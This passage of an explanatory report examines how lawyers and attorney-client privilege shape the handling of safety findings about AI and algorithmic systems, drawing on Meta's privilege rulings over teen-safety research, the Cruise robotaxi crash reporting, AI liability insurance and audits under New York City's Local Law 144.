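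But a hiring tool can reject women unfairly for years without causing an emergency, so nobody at the retailer would have an obvious moment to call a hotline. The retailer may not have a hotline to call, either. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that separate policies now cover most cyber risk, while AI risks fall under several existing kinds of insurance. According to Schwarcz and colleagues, an insurer typically doesn't appoint a lawyer under a standard general liability policy until someone sues. A hacked company also often depends on outside investigators to learn what happened, while the retailer's analyst can find the gap in how the tool treats men and women from the retailer's own records.

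The retailer's bias test before launch therefore resembles a security test before an attack. The interviews were more reassuring about those security tests, because most companies kept running them, although a few lawyers suppressed the worst results. However, privilege could make the results of AI tests easier to suppress. Privilege rarely covers security tests, so lawyers gained little by restricting access to them, but the Workday ruling gives lawyers a reason to restrict access to bias tests.

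AI insurance may also come to look more like cyber insurance. In April 2026 Wolff said that most insurers had not excluded AI from their ordinary policies and had seen few AI claims. Later that month, the news site The Information found that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report by the think tank CSIS. Both accounts can be true, because the approval rate doesn't show how many insurers asked. If exclusions spread, more deployers will need the separate AI policies that several start-ups already sell. Those policies could come with a hotline and a panel of law firms.

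Companies could buy plenty of cyber insurance, but it did little for their security. Sharkey and Abraham (2025), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect the market to supply cover for AI, as it has for earlier kinds of liability, but that cover may also do little for safety.

Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies to Schwarcz and Wolff more directly. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, accepts that insurers sometimes consider paying for lawyers a safer investment than paying for safety measures, and that cyber insurers have occasionally supplied lawyers who kept findings from the client. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) likewise says there is no reason to think AI "will be immune", though it too relies on the experience of cyber insurance.

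Trout nevertheless thinks insurers can reduce the harm AI does. Cyber insurers now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying only on questionnaires, and they agree on some basic safeguards, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login. AI insurers could test systems fairly cheaply by red-teaming them. Even crude premiums rise as a company deploys more AI, which discourages the company from taking on too much risk. Trout also cites the workers' compensation laws of the 1910s, which made US employers responsible for injuries at work. Insurers then sent inspectors and safety engineers into workplaces, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945.

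For this to happen with AI, Trout says, the law must clarify who is liable and force companies to disclose more. Trout credits data breach reporting laws with turning cyber insurers and their customers back towards preventing harm. Yet those laws were already in force when the 23 lawyers described keeping findings out of writing. The laws require companies to report that a breach happened but to say little about its cause, which the lawyers kept out of the reports. A similar law for AI could make the retailer disclose that its hiring tool had failed without requiring anyone to write down why.

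## What do court records and investigations show about lawyers handling safety findings?

Messages and testimony at a trial in August 2026 showed that Meta's lawyers had staff take figures about harm to teenagers out of slides for the head of Instagram, which uses AI to choose what people see. In 2023 Cruise, a company that ran self-driving taxis, failed to tell regulators that one of its cars had dragged an injured woman along a street, although more than 100 of its employees knew.

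### Four documents about teenagers

The District of Columbia sued Meta in October 2023, alleging that it broke consumer protection law. Meta handed over documents in discovery, then asked for four of them back after the District pointed out that they seemed to contain legal advice. Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia ordered Meta to produce them on 23 October 2025 (*Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*).

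The documents are conversations between Meta researchers, dated November 2022 to July 2023, so they record what the researchers understood the lawyers to have said. In the first two, researchers passed on advice to remove parts of their research showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use them. The third describes lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health. The fourth is about legal advice on a presentation to executives about teenagers' exposure to harmful content. Williams wrote that counsel had "explicitly advised" researchers to "remove", "block", "limit" and "update" their research.

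Williams assumed that the documents were privileged. The District argued that Meta had waived the privilege when a senior executive publicly denied that the company buried research it disliked, but Williams rejected this argument because the executive had not revealed any legal advice. Magistrate Judge Beeler later treated Workday's public "AI Fact Sheet" in much the same way.

But Williams accepted that the crime-fraud exception applied. D.C. courts extend it to misconduct that is "fundamentally inconsistent with the basic premises of the adversary system". To show what the privilege is for, she quoted an old remark that half of a decent lawyer's practice is "telling would-be clients that they are damned fools and should stop". Lawsuits over teenagers' mental health had been pending in a California federal court since at least October 2022, a month before the first document. In her view,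 lawyers who told researchers to change their work to limit Meta's liability were helping to obscure that liability during the litigation.

She found only probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that Meta had acted on its lawyers' advice to commit misconduct. She wrote that whether it actually did so was "not a question before the Court". A Meta spokesperson told Bloomberg Law, in *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025), that these were "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" and that nobody had deleted or destroyed research findings. That reply doesn't fully answer the third document, because a study blocked by lawyers produces no findings to delete.

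Meta asked Williams to reconsider, and she refused in January 2026. According to *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs* (Curley, 2026), she said the company could not use "sleight of hand" to recharacterise the documents' contents.

### Why judges disagreed about the same documents

Two California courts examined the same four documents that January and refused to apply the exception.

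| Date | Court | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 October 2025 | D.C. Superior Court | Exception applies to all four documents | Probable cause that Meta followed advice to obscure its liability |
| 12 January 2026 | Federal magistrate judge, California | Exception refused | Meta still had the earlier versions of the research and had to produce them |
| 15 January 2026 | State court, Los Angeles | Exception refused | No showing that Meta destroyed or concealed evidence |
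| 18 May 2026 | Federal magistrate judge, California | Exception refused again for messages about the slides | Messages stay privileged, but Meta must produce the original slides |
| 16 July 2026 | D.C. Court of Appeals | Refused to overturn the D.C. order | The order was not clearly and indisputably wrong |
| 25 August 2026 | Federal district judge, California | Ordered Meta to reveal a chat about the slides | The lawyers were giving business advice |

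The magistrate judge, Peter Kang, had more evidence than Williams. Employees had given sworn statements that Meta's lawyers never advised them to "delete, conceal, alter, or amend research data, results, or conclusions". Williams declined to consider that evidence, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026). The legal standards also differed, because the D.C. courts ask for probable cause, while federal courts in California can require proof that the exception more likely than not applies.

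Kang then asked what had happened to each piece of research. *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026) gives his reasoning at length. It dates the ruling to June, but the wording matches the January order. The first two documents concerned a proposal for a study called MYST. Staff had discussed changing the proposal's language but "ultimately" did not, and Meta had already produced seven versions of the study. The third document discussed redesigning the study but contained no instruction to alter or destroy evidence. The fourth concerned a set of slides and was the only one where staff had made the changes counsel suggested.

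Kang concluded that Meta had destroyed nothing, since it had kept the earlier versions. He ordered Meta to produce them so that the plaintiffs could see what had changed. Meta could keep the lawyers' messages confidential on the condition that it produced those versions, according to *Meta didn't engage in evidence destruction in social media case* (Yuan, 2026). Kang said his ruling would lose its basis if the earlier versions turned out not to exist.

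The Los Angeles court stated the rule more broadly. It held that legal advice about "the direction of a client's future research activities" and about whether to publish the results is privileged, so long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in the lawsuit. An opponent may criticise the research or point out that the company never published it, but is not entitled to see the lawyers' advice on those choices.

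These rulings aim to protect evidence for a jury, not to get it to the people who run the product. Keeping the original slides in an archive doesn't inform an executive who sees only the edited version. The Los Angeles rule also gives the most protection when advice comes early. If the retailer's lawyer tells the personnel department not to compare the hiring tool's pass rates for men and women, there is no report to preserve, and the advice stays secret.

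Meta asked the D.C. appeal court for mandamus, an extraordinary order that overrules a lower court before the case ends. MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026) quotes the court as saying that it could grant this "only if the record clearly and indisputably foreclosed" Williams's conclusion. The court could therefore deny the petition without agreeing with Williams, so its decision did not settle the disagreement.

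The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, and NetChoice, a trade association of online businesses, had jointly supported Meta's petition. They argued that the exception should apply only if a client seeks or uses legal advice to do something unlawful. Good advice on avoiding lawsuits often makes a case harder to prove, they said, so ordinary advice would lose its protection if "obfuscating" liability were enough to trigger the exception. They also objected to Williams's second reason, given in January, that the documents were direct evidence of consumer fraud. They said that under this reasoning a company could lose the privilege whenever an opponent accused it of fraud.

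The brief's examples of ordinary advice are reasonable. A lawyer might notice that a draft presents one employee's speculation as the company's conclusion, or that an employee has written "this is negligence" in notes. The Chamber and NetChoice also warned that if companies can't rely on privilege, they may stop consulting lawyers about such wording and censor themselves instead. That would be worse for safety than careful editing, because an employee who is afraid to write anything down leaves no earlier draft to recover.

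Their legal objection is strong, since Williams did not find that anyone had destroyed evidence. But the examples don't match everything Meta's lawyers did, which included removing some of the measurements from the slides.

### The virtual reality researchers

In September 2025 a group of current and former Meta employees gave Congress documents about the company's research on children who use virtual reality. They said that after Frances Haugen, a former product manager, leaked internal research in 2021, Meta's lawyers began to screen, edit and sometimes veto studies of young people's safety. According to the disclosures, Meta suggested that researchers reduce the risk of handling sensitive topics by involving lawyers, so that attorney-client privilege would cover their communications, or by describing findings more vaguely and avoiding words such as "illegal". General Motors had similarly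 advised its engineers against using the word "defect", and Google had told staff to copy in lawyers.

One of the researchers, Jason Sattizahn, described an interview with a family in Germany in which a teenager said that adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother, who was under ten, in virtual reality. Sattizahn said his boss then ordered the team to delete the recording and the written notes of what the teenager had said. If so, Meta lost a first-hand report of a serious hazard, though by his account the order came from a manager, not a lawyer.

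Meta said the group had stitched together a few examples to fit a false narrative. The company said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in virtual reality since the start of 2022, some of them about young people's safety. It also said that privacy law requires companies to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. That could be a lawful reason to erase a child's personal details, but a researcher could still record, without naming anyone, that an adult had approached a child. The number of approved studies shows that research continued, but it is little evidence against the charge that lawyers changed the questions or the findings.

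The states suing Meta in federal court in Oakland wanted Sattizahn to tell jurors that in-house lawyers had pushed him to change his findings. Meta argued that those conversations were privileged. On 21 August 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to bar his testimony broadly and said she would consider each communication separately. The Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026) reports her view that a lawyer's comments on ongoing research are business advice. "Lawyers who give business advice cannot shield business advice even when it involves risk," she said.

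Gonzalez Rogers did not endorse Sattizahn's account. She ruled that one exhibit was privileged because it consisted entirely of a lawyer's legal opinion, and she doubted that research on virtual reality was relevant to a case about Instagram and Facebook. A Los Angeles judge had already restricted Sattizahn's testimony in a similar case under California's different rules. Gonzalez Rogers also said that a witness may be able to describe a report as it was before a lawyer had it changed, even if the lawyer's instruction is privileged, so a jury could learn what the company removed without hearing why.

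### The slides for the head of Instagram

Four days later Gonzalez Rogers applied the same distinction to a 7 July 2023 chat between Instagram employees. Kang had let Meta withhold parts of it, but she overruled him during the trial because the hidden passages contained business advice. The states showed the jury the full chat that day. Its date and subject match the fourth D.C. document, so it is probably the same conversation.

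The employees were preparing slides on teenagers' safety for Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, and Max Eulenstein, its head of product. According to the slides, as reported by MLex (2026), teenagers saw content about bullying, suicide, self-harm, hate and nudity at 1.5 times the rate of adults, and content about eating disorders at 2.5 times the adult rate. These figures are a hazard record about a deployed AI system, since Instagram's algorithms help decide what each user sees.

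One company lawyer began editing the slides and at least five others joined in. They removed the figures and changed a statement that teenagers and parents "are worried about social media" to one that they "care deeply" about it. Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, wrote that the edits "could change the outcome of the discussions". A colleague, Meagan Palatino, guessed that the lawyers "don't want a paper trail" leading to executives who might have to testify. She later shared an in-house lawyer's instruction to get the slides "buttoned up so there's no litigation exposure risk" for Eulenstein or Mosseri.

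Palatino's comment about a paper trail was speculation, but the lawyer's instruction supports it. Mosseri testified that the exchange was "all news to me" and that he had never encouraged people to bring him less information. He described legal review as a way to make sure executives get accurate information, and Michigan Public reports that he said it "makes sense" for the document's creators to want that. Accuracy would justify correcting a figure or explaining how staff had calculated it. But the lawyer's instruction was about litigation, and changing "worried" to "care deeply" made the slides less precise.

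Engadget's *Adam Mosseri says it's 'news to me' that Instagram employees limited his exposure to safety data* describes Fogu's testimony that he was "surprised", because nobody had previously told him to "hide data from leadership". The figures may still have reached the executives. Fogu said the lawyers' edits did not stop him from giving the executives the data orally, and that reports linked in the slides contained it. The Jerusalem Post (2026) reports that he also said, under questioning by Meta's lawyer, that the 1.5 figure appeared on a different slide.

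Fogu called the presentation the "catalyst" for Teen Accounts, the protections Instagram launched in 2024. If he is right, the executives acted on the hazard even though lawyers had removed some of the evidence. That is a more encouraging outcome than investigators described in the interviews about cyberattacks, where they complained that companies lost or ignored advice given only by telephone. But Fogu still works for Meta, and Gonzalez Rogers was openly sceptical of some of his answers. His testimony also can't show whether the executives would have acted sooner, or done more, if the figures had stayed at the front of the presentation.

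Mosseri testified that, after the 2021 leak, Instagram also moved people working on sensitive research about teenagers into a single team and gave fewer employees access to the research. As a result, an engineer who adjusts the recommendation algorithm may not know what the researchers have found.

On 26 August, the day after Mosseri and Fogu testified, Meta settled with 29 states before a verdict, agreeing to pay up to $17.1 billion and change its products, according to Law360's *In re* (2026). The companies and states had almost certainly been negotiating such a large deal for longer than a day, so the timing doesn't show that the chat forced Meta to settle. Gonzalez Rogers approved the settlement the same day and raised concerns about how Meta was handling privilege.

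Those concerns went beyond one chat. In March, plaintiffs had said they would seek sanctions over 73,841 documents that Meta first listed as privileged and then produced months after the deadline for gathering evidence (Atkins, 2026, *Meta To Face Sanctions Bid Over Addiction MDL Privilege Log*). In September, Gonzalez Rogers ordered Meta to reconsider its privilege claims on 300 documents. The plaintiffs alleged a "culture of privilege abuse" and pointed to Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", a common abbreviation for attorney-client privilege, according to Law360's *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*. The hats may have been a joke, so the number of withdrawn claims is better evidence that Meta had withheld too much, although it doesn't show that the documents concerned safety or that anyone withheld them in bad faith.

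The distinction between legal and business advice could matter more to the retailer than the crime-fraud exception. Beeler, who sits in the same federal district as Gonzalez Rogers, had protected Workday's bias tests because they served legal advice. Meta's lawyers, by contrast, edited a presentation that product staff were preparing for their managers. If the retailer's counsel tells the analyst to delete the pass rates from their own slides, a judge who agrees with Gonzalez Rogers could let a jury read that instruction.

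### The chatbot rules that lawyers approved

Reuters reported in August 2025 on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots could say. The rules allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It said the passages about children were erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, and that it had removed them after Reuters asked about them. A spokesperson acknowledged that the company had enforced its rules inconsistently.

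Meta staff had written this hazard into the rules as acceptable behaviour, and several departments had the chance to object. The legal department's approval doesn't show what its lawyers said beforehand. They may have warned against the passages and been overruled by management, or considered only whether the rules broke the law. But colleagues who see that the legal department has approved a document may assume that someone has checked whether it is safe.

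The case is also evidence against the simplest version of the claim that lawyers make AI safer. The passages remained after legal review, and Meta removed them only when a reporter asked about them.

### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that built and operated its cars. The robotaxi ran into her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

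Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what its staff had told officials. The firm interviewed 88 employees, reviewed more than 200,000 documents and reported in January 2024. It found that before Cruise met regulators on 3 October 2023, more than 100 employees, including senior managers and members of the legal department, knew that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian.

Cruise's staff planned to play officials the full video of the crash and let them see for themselves what had happened. In several meetings, internet connection problems probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly or in full, and nobody from Cruise told them about the dragging. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written report to NHTSA, the federal car safety agency. It gave reporters an incomplete account and did not correct it once it had the full video.

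Quinn Emanuel said the evidence did not establish that Cruise's staff had intended to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. Cruise had chosen and paid the firm, so the finding on intent deserves some caution, although the report did criticise Cruise. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, and prosecutors agreed to defer the charge.

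Cruise's other fines were also small for a company of its size. It agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for its incomplete crash reports and California's utilities regulator $112,500. The three penalties totaled about $2.1 million.

Losing its permits did Cruise far more harm. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended them on 24 October 2023, saying the cars were unsafe and Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise soon stopped driverless operations across the United States. Its chief executive resigned. The company dismissed nine senior people, including leaders of its legal and government affairs teams, and cut about a quarter of its workforce. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

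The concealment did not cause all of that. The crash alone might have led California to suspend the permits, and General Motors also cited the time and money it would need to expand the business in a competitive market. But Cruise needed regulators' permission to operate, so damaging their trust was likely to hurt the company more than admitting what the video showed. The retailer needs no permit to use its hiring tool, and a regulator may never ask about the tool, so the retailer risks less by keeping quiet.

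The lawyers' role is harder to establish here than in the Meta case. Some of them knew about the dragging, and the company still told regulators too little, but Quinn Emanuel did not find that lawyers had deliberately planned to hide it. Cruise's engineers had the video, so the company's silence did not keep the hazard from them. In November 2023 Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to change the software that had made the robotaxi pull over. In the meantime, regulators and the public who shared the streets with those cars lacked the information.

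### Which cases reach the public

Legal scholars have long warned against treating court cases as a typical sample. George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in 1984 that people settle most disputes whose outcome they can predict, so the disputes that reach trial differ systematically from those that settle. Meta's documents went through further selection. Governments and families sued because they believed that Meta's products had harmed children. Their lawyers searched the company's files for the most damaging passages, and journalists quoted the most striking of those. The D.C. attorney general had the four documents because Meta handed them over before claiming that they were privileged.

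Privilege also hides good advice. If one of Meta's lawyers persuaded managers to drop a dangerous feature, the conversation would normally stay confidential. Meta could waive the privilege, but might then have to disclose less flattering advice too. Outsiders may therefore see the feature disappear without knowing that a lawyer was involved.

The public record could overstate how often lawyers hide hazards compared with how often they help fix them. Suppose, using invented figures, that lawyers at many companies persuade managers to fix 1,000 hazards and keep another 100 from the people who could fix them. If 5% of the hidden hazards come out in court but only 0.1% of the helpful advice does, the public will learn of five failures and one success, even though successes were ten times as common.

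Court records can also understate how often lawyers restrict safety findings. Lawyers who advise by telephone leave less for a plaintiff to find, and a study that nobody started leaves no drafts. The companies that were best at keeping hazards out of their files would rarely appear in court records. The known cases are therefore good evidence that lawyers sometimes restrict safety findings, and of how they do it, but they can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

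In September 2026 plaintiffs asked Gonzalez Rogers to appoint a special master, an outside expert who would check Meta's privilege claims. A special master would see both helpful and harmful advice, including documents that neither side would choose to show a jury. But a special master decides only whether each document is privileged, and would have no reason to ask whether the advice made anyone safer.

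## Why did so few New York employers publish the bias audits the law required?

New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to publish bias audits of certain hiring tools since July 2023, but by November 2024 researchers had found only 44 reports. The law lets employers decide whether it covers their tools, and most employers that answered a survey said it did not. Auditors also described clients that paid for an audit and then kept it private, though nobody has shown that lawyers told them to. Unlike the court records on Meta and Cruise, this evidence concerns AI deployers directly and includes many companies whose files no lawsuit or scandal had exposed.

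### What an employer has to publish

The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to fill jobs or decide promotions in the city. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), they must hire an independent auditor to test the tool every year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. They must also post a summary of the results on their website and tell candidates that they use the tool. The vendor that built the tool has no such duty. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, with penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

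The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the department's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion. The retailer's tool decides who gets an interview, so the law covers it for jobs in New York. If recruiters treated the tool's output as one factor among several and gave it no extra weight, the law wouldn't cover it. The retailer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool and doesn't have to report that decision to anyone.

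The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which is the tool's pass rate for a group divided by its pass rate for the most successful group. For the retailer's tool, the ratio for women is 0.35 ÷ 0.50, or 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule, a federal guideline, agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of disparate impact. The tool would have to pass 40% of women to reach 0.8. The guideline is only a rule of thumb. An employer with a ratio below 0.8 may still be able to justify its tool, and one above it can still lose a discrimination case.

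Some tools give applicants a score instead of passing or failing them. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues object in *Auditing the Audits* (2025) that employers set their own cutoffs, which may be far from the median. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply to the retailer, and half of each group scores above the median. The published ratio is 1.0. But if the retailer interviews only the top 10%, and that group includes 14% of the men and 6% of the women, the ratio of women's interview rate to men's is 0.43.

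Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the retailer could publish its 0.70 and keep using the tool without violating that law.

### The search for audits

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers for audits, as a job seeker might. The students searched in October and November 2023 and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. After checking what the students found and writing to the employers, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling candidates about a tool. Only 11 employers had published both.

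That is an audit rate of about 5%, but it isn't an estimate for the whole city. The researchers drew their sample from employers that hire Cornell graduates, leading internship providers, and employers they already knew had published an audit. Including the last group probably raised the rate.

Wright and colleagues also warn against treating the other 95% as lawbreakers. They use the term "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell whether an employer with no audit on its website is breaking the law or has no tool that the law covers. Researchers can count the employers that comply, but they can't calculate a rate of non-compliance without knowing how many employers the law covers.

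### Was the law simply not relevant to most employers?

Survey answers suggest that most employers thought the law did not apply to them. Of the 26 that completed the researchers' survey, 23 said this. One company said it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. Only about 7% of the 387 employers surveyed completed the survey, and the researchers had no way to check the answers.

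Most large employers probably had an automated tool. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, while an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Such software often, but not always, includes automated screening. Many companies probably decided that their recruiters' involvement put their tool outside the law.

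Lawyers and auditors described this reasoning to Fleischer-Black for *NYC AI Audit Law*, a September 2023 article. Paul White, an auditor, said several clients put their audits aside after the city published its final definition that April, arguing that their staff were involved enough in the decisions for the law not to apply. Jey Kumarasamy, a lawyer, thought many companies were reasonably taking this position, but also said that in many cases recruiters would not look at the lowest-ranked applications. In those cases, the tool alone has determined the outcome for applicants near the bottom of the list.

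When the city asked for comments on its proposed rules, civil society groups warned that the words "substantially assist" would let employers declare themselves exempt. Industry groups wanted to keep the words, and the city kept them.

Other explanations probably account for fewer of the missing audits. Some employers, particularly small ones, may not have known about the law. But large employers have long reported workforce statistics, and one online hearing on the rules crashed because so many people joined. The employers that said the law didn't apply to them had heard of it by the time they answered.

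Some audits were hard to find. Employers put them in website footers, FAQs and downloadable files, and the survey turned up two that the students had missed. Companies can also send the notice to candidates by post or email, so failing to find a notice online is even weaker evidence of a violation than failing to find an audit. James Sherer, another lawyer who spoke to Fleischer-Black, said some companies might have read "publish" to mean giving the results only to candidates. Yet Gerchick and colleagues searched for hundreds of hours over more than a year and found reports from only 31 employers and vendors.

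A shortage of auditors could explain some of the missing audits in the autumn of 2023, when bias auditing was a new business. Auditors also struggled to get data from vendors, and some employers had never recorded applicants' sex or race. These problems should have eased with time, so the low number of published audits a year later suggests that these delays were not the main reason.

A few employers responded to the law by giving up AI hiring tools, even though the city was not enforcing it, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). The law does not require audits of human screeners, so employers do not have to check whether they treat applicants more fairly than the software did.

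### Audits that clients paid for and kept private

*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) is based on interviews with 16 people who had experience of the law, held between July and December 2023. Most of them sold audits or related services, and two came from law firms. The researchers sorted what people said into 16 themes, and two team members coded each interview separately. Some auditors whose names appear on published audits declined to take part. The researchers did not set out to interview employers or their in-house counsel, so the study gives the auditors' view of their clients' decisions.

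*Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024), a companion report, says that some auditors had prepared audits for clients that then chose not to publish them. Some clients preferred to wait to see whether the city would impose penalties. A person who had worked for a vendor explained the reluctance: "Everybody is scared about putting anything out that's below point eight."

Wright and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the interview project, add that more than one auditor had clients that paid for an audit of a tool the law covered but declined to post the audit. This is firsthand evidence from the auditors, but neither publication gives the number of clients that did this or the ratios in their audits.

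Lawyers come up much less in the interviews. Groves and colleagues mention that auditors had to negotiate with legal counsel about whether a tool was covered, and that law firms selling audit services might judge whether a client was complying and suggest how it could comply. They do not report that any lawyer advised a client to withhold a finished audit.

Wright and colleagues write that counsel "may advise" employers that breaking the city's law is less risky than publishing evidence for a discrimination suit. They offer this as a possible reason for what the auditors described. It is plausible, since Sherer told Fleischer-Black that litigators could collect the details of published audits. But a personnel director worried about bad publicity could make the same decision without asking a lawyer.

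There is better evidence that lawyers helped decide whether the law applied. This is ordinary legal work, and a lawyer who correctly tells a client that it needs no audit has done nothing wrong. The effect on applicants depends on how recruiters then use the tool. If the retailer's lawyer advises recruiters to weigh other factors, and they do, some women whom the tool would have rejected may get interviews. If the recruiters keep accepting the tool's choices, women are no better off, and the retailer no longer publishes the figure.

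### Why withholding a bad result can be cheaper

An employer that publishes a low ratio gives rejected applicants a reason to sue and their lawyers initial evidence. The EEOC, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, can also see the ratio. Wright and colleagues point out that no federal body has promised to protect employers that publish such results under a local law.

An employer that withholds the audit risks only the city's penalty, which at $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. That is more than the $365,000 one company paid in 2023 to settle an EEOC suit over hiring software that rejected older applicants. The penalty might be higher, because the law doesn't say whether each applicant or job posting counts as a separate violation. But an employer also has to consider how likely it is to be fined.

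Suppose, with invented figures, that publishing the 0.70 ratio would raise the retailer's chance of losing a $1 million discrimination case by five percentage points. Publishing would then cost the retailer $50,000 on average. If it withheld the audit and had a 1% chance of paying the full $547,500 penalty, withholding would cost about $5,500 on average. Publishing would save the retailer money only if the chance of that penalty rose above about 9%.

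Withholding the audit is riskier than it looks from these figures, because the audit stays in the retailer's files. A rejected applicant who sues could probably get it in discovery, since privilege is unlikely to cover an audit the law requires. The applicant's lawyers could then show the jury both the low ratio and the decision to hide it. Withholding the audit mainly makes a lawsuit less likely, while an employer that skips the audit has no such document to turn over if it is sued.

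A careful employer can also find out the likely result before it orders the official audit. DLA Piper suggests that companies consider having outside counsel conduct a "privileged review" of their existing audits to find and fix gaps. The retailer's counsel could go further and direct a private test of the tool, as Workday's lawyers did. If the test showed the ratio of 0.70, the retailer could repair the tool, change how recruiters use it, or stop using it for jobs in New York. Any of these would let the retailer avoid publishing the 0.70, but only the repair would make the tool itself fairer to women who apply in other cities.

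### Do the published ratios look too good?

If employers withhold bad audits, the published ones should make hiring tools look better than they are, an effect researchers call publication bias. Wright and colleagues thought they saw signs of it. Only 9 of the 386 ratios in the reports they examined fell below 0.8, the threshold for the four-fifths rule, yet auditors in the interview project had said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violate that rule.

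The researchers also knew of one employer that had taken down its audit before their search began. An archived copy showed impact ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer did not reply to their questions, and it may have removed the audit because it had stopped using the tool in New York.

But some companies did publish low ratios. Fleischer-Black compared five of the earliest audits.

| Company | Applicants in the audit | Lowest ratio reported |
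|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | 263,064 | 0.90 |
| Bloomberg | 7,930 | 0.83 |
| NBCUniversal | 4.1 million, from several employers | 0.82 |
| Frito-Lay | Not stated | 0.62 |
| The Hartford | 140 and 136, for two jobs | 0.33, in a group of fewer than ten people |

The Hartford's ratio of 0.33 may mean very little, because in a group of six applicants, one more success changes the pass rate by 17 percentage points. The Hartford's auditor warned that ratios from such small samples could be "volatile or meaningless". Law 144 lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which prevents some misleading figures but also hides how a tool treats small groups, such as Native American applicants.

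Gerchick and colleagues later assembled a much larger collection, with 116 audits in the 44 reports, and found that 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. That figure is a share of audits, while 9 in 386 is a share of ratios, and one audit can contain many ratios. NBCUniversal's has 23, covering sex, race and combinations of the two. If 9 in every 386 ratios were low and the low ones were spread randomly across audits, an audit of that size would have about a 42% chance of containing at least one.

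An auditor who says that most tools violate the four-fifths rule may well mean that most have at least one low ratio. The published audits largely fit that description. The published ratios are therefore weak evidence that employers hid bad results, and the auditors' accounts of unpublished reports are stronger evidence.

It is still suspicious that every low ratio Gerchick and colleagues found involved race, either alone or combined with sex. The retailer's 0.70 for women would have been the only low ratio in the collection based on sex alone. Most tools may treat men and women similarly, or employers with results like the retailer's may not have published them.

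The published ratios may also be wrong. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and a few audits had more applicants with missing details than with complete ones. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8 under the extreme assumption that all the unknown applicants belonged to whichever group was being measured. If the unknown applicants had the same mix of sex and race as the rest, the figure was 28%.

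The law also lets an employer rely on data pooled from other companies that use the same tool, so its published audit may contain little information about its own hiring. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of real applicants, and one auditor generated the scores with a random number function. Publishing such a report is closer to symbolic compliance than to concealment, because it can satisfy the duty to publish without showing how the tool treats real people.

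### Did the law change anything inside companies?

Some auditors told Groves and colleagues that the law gave companies a reason to keep better data, train staff and discuss how they used AI. One compared clients' reactions to bad results to the stages of grief. Clients first insisted that they had supplied the wrong data, then despaired, and finally accepted the finding. These accounts give some support to the view that a legal duty to test makes companies confront a hazard, even when the public never sees the result.

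The auditors also sold the additional services they were praising, and the study did not measure whether any client's ratios improved. Comparing audits over time might show whether they did, but Gerchick and colleagues could match only 13 of the 25 audits from 2023 to a 2024 audit. Some employers had overwritten the old audit with a new one at the same web address.

### How the city enforced the law

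In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. It concluded that the enforcement system was ineffective. The city relied mainly on complaints and received very few. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's telephone hotline, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department responsible for enforcement, according to DLA Piper. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. Even with a working hotline, applicants who don't know that a tool screened them would not complain.

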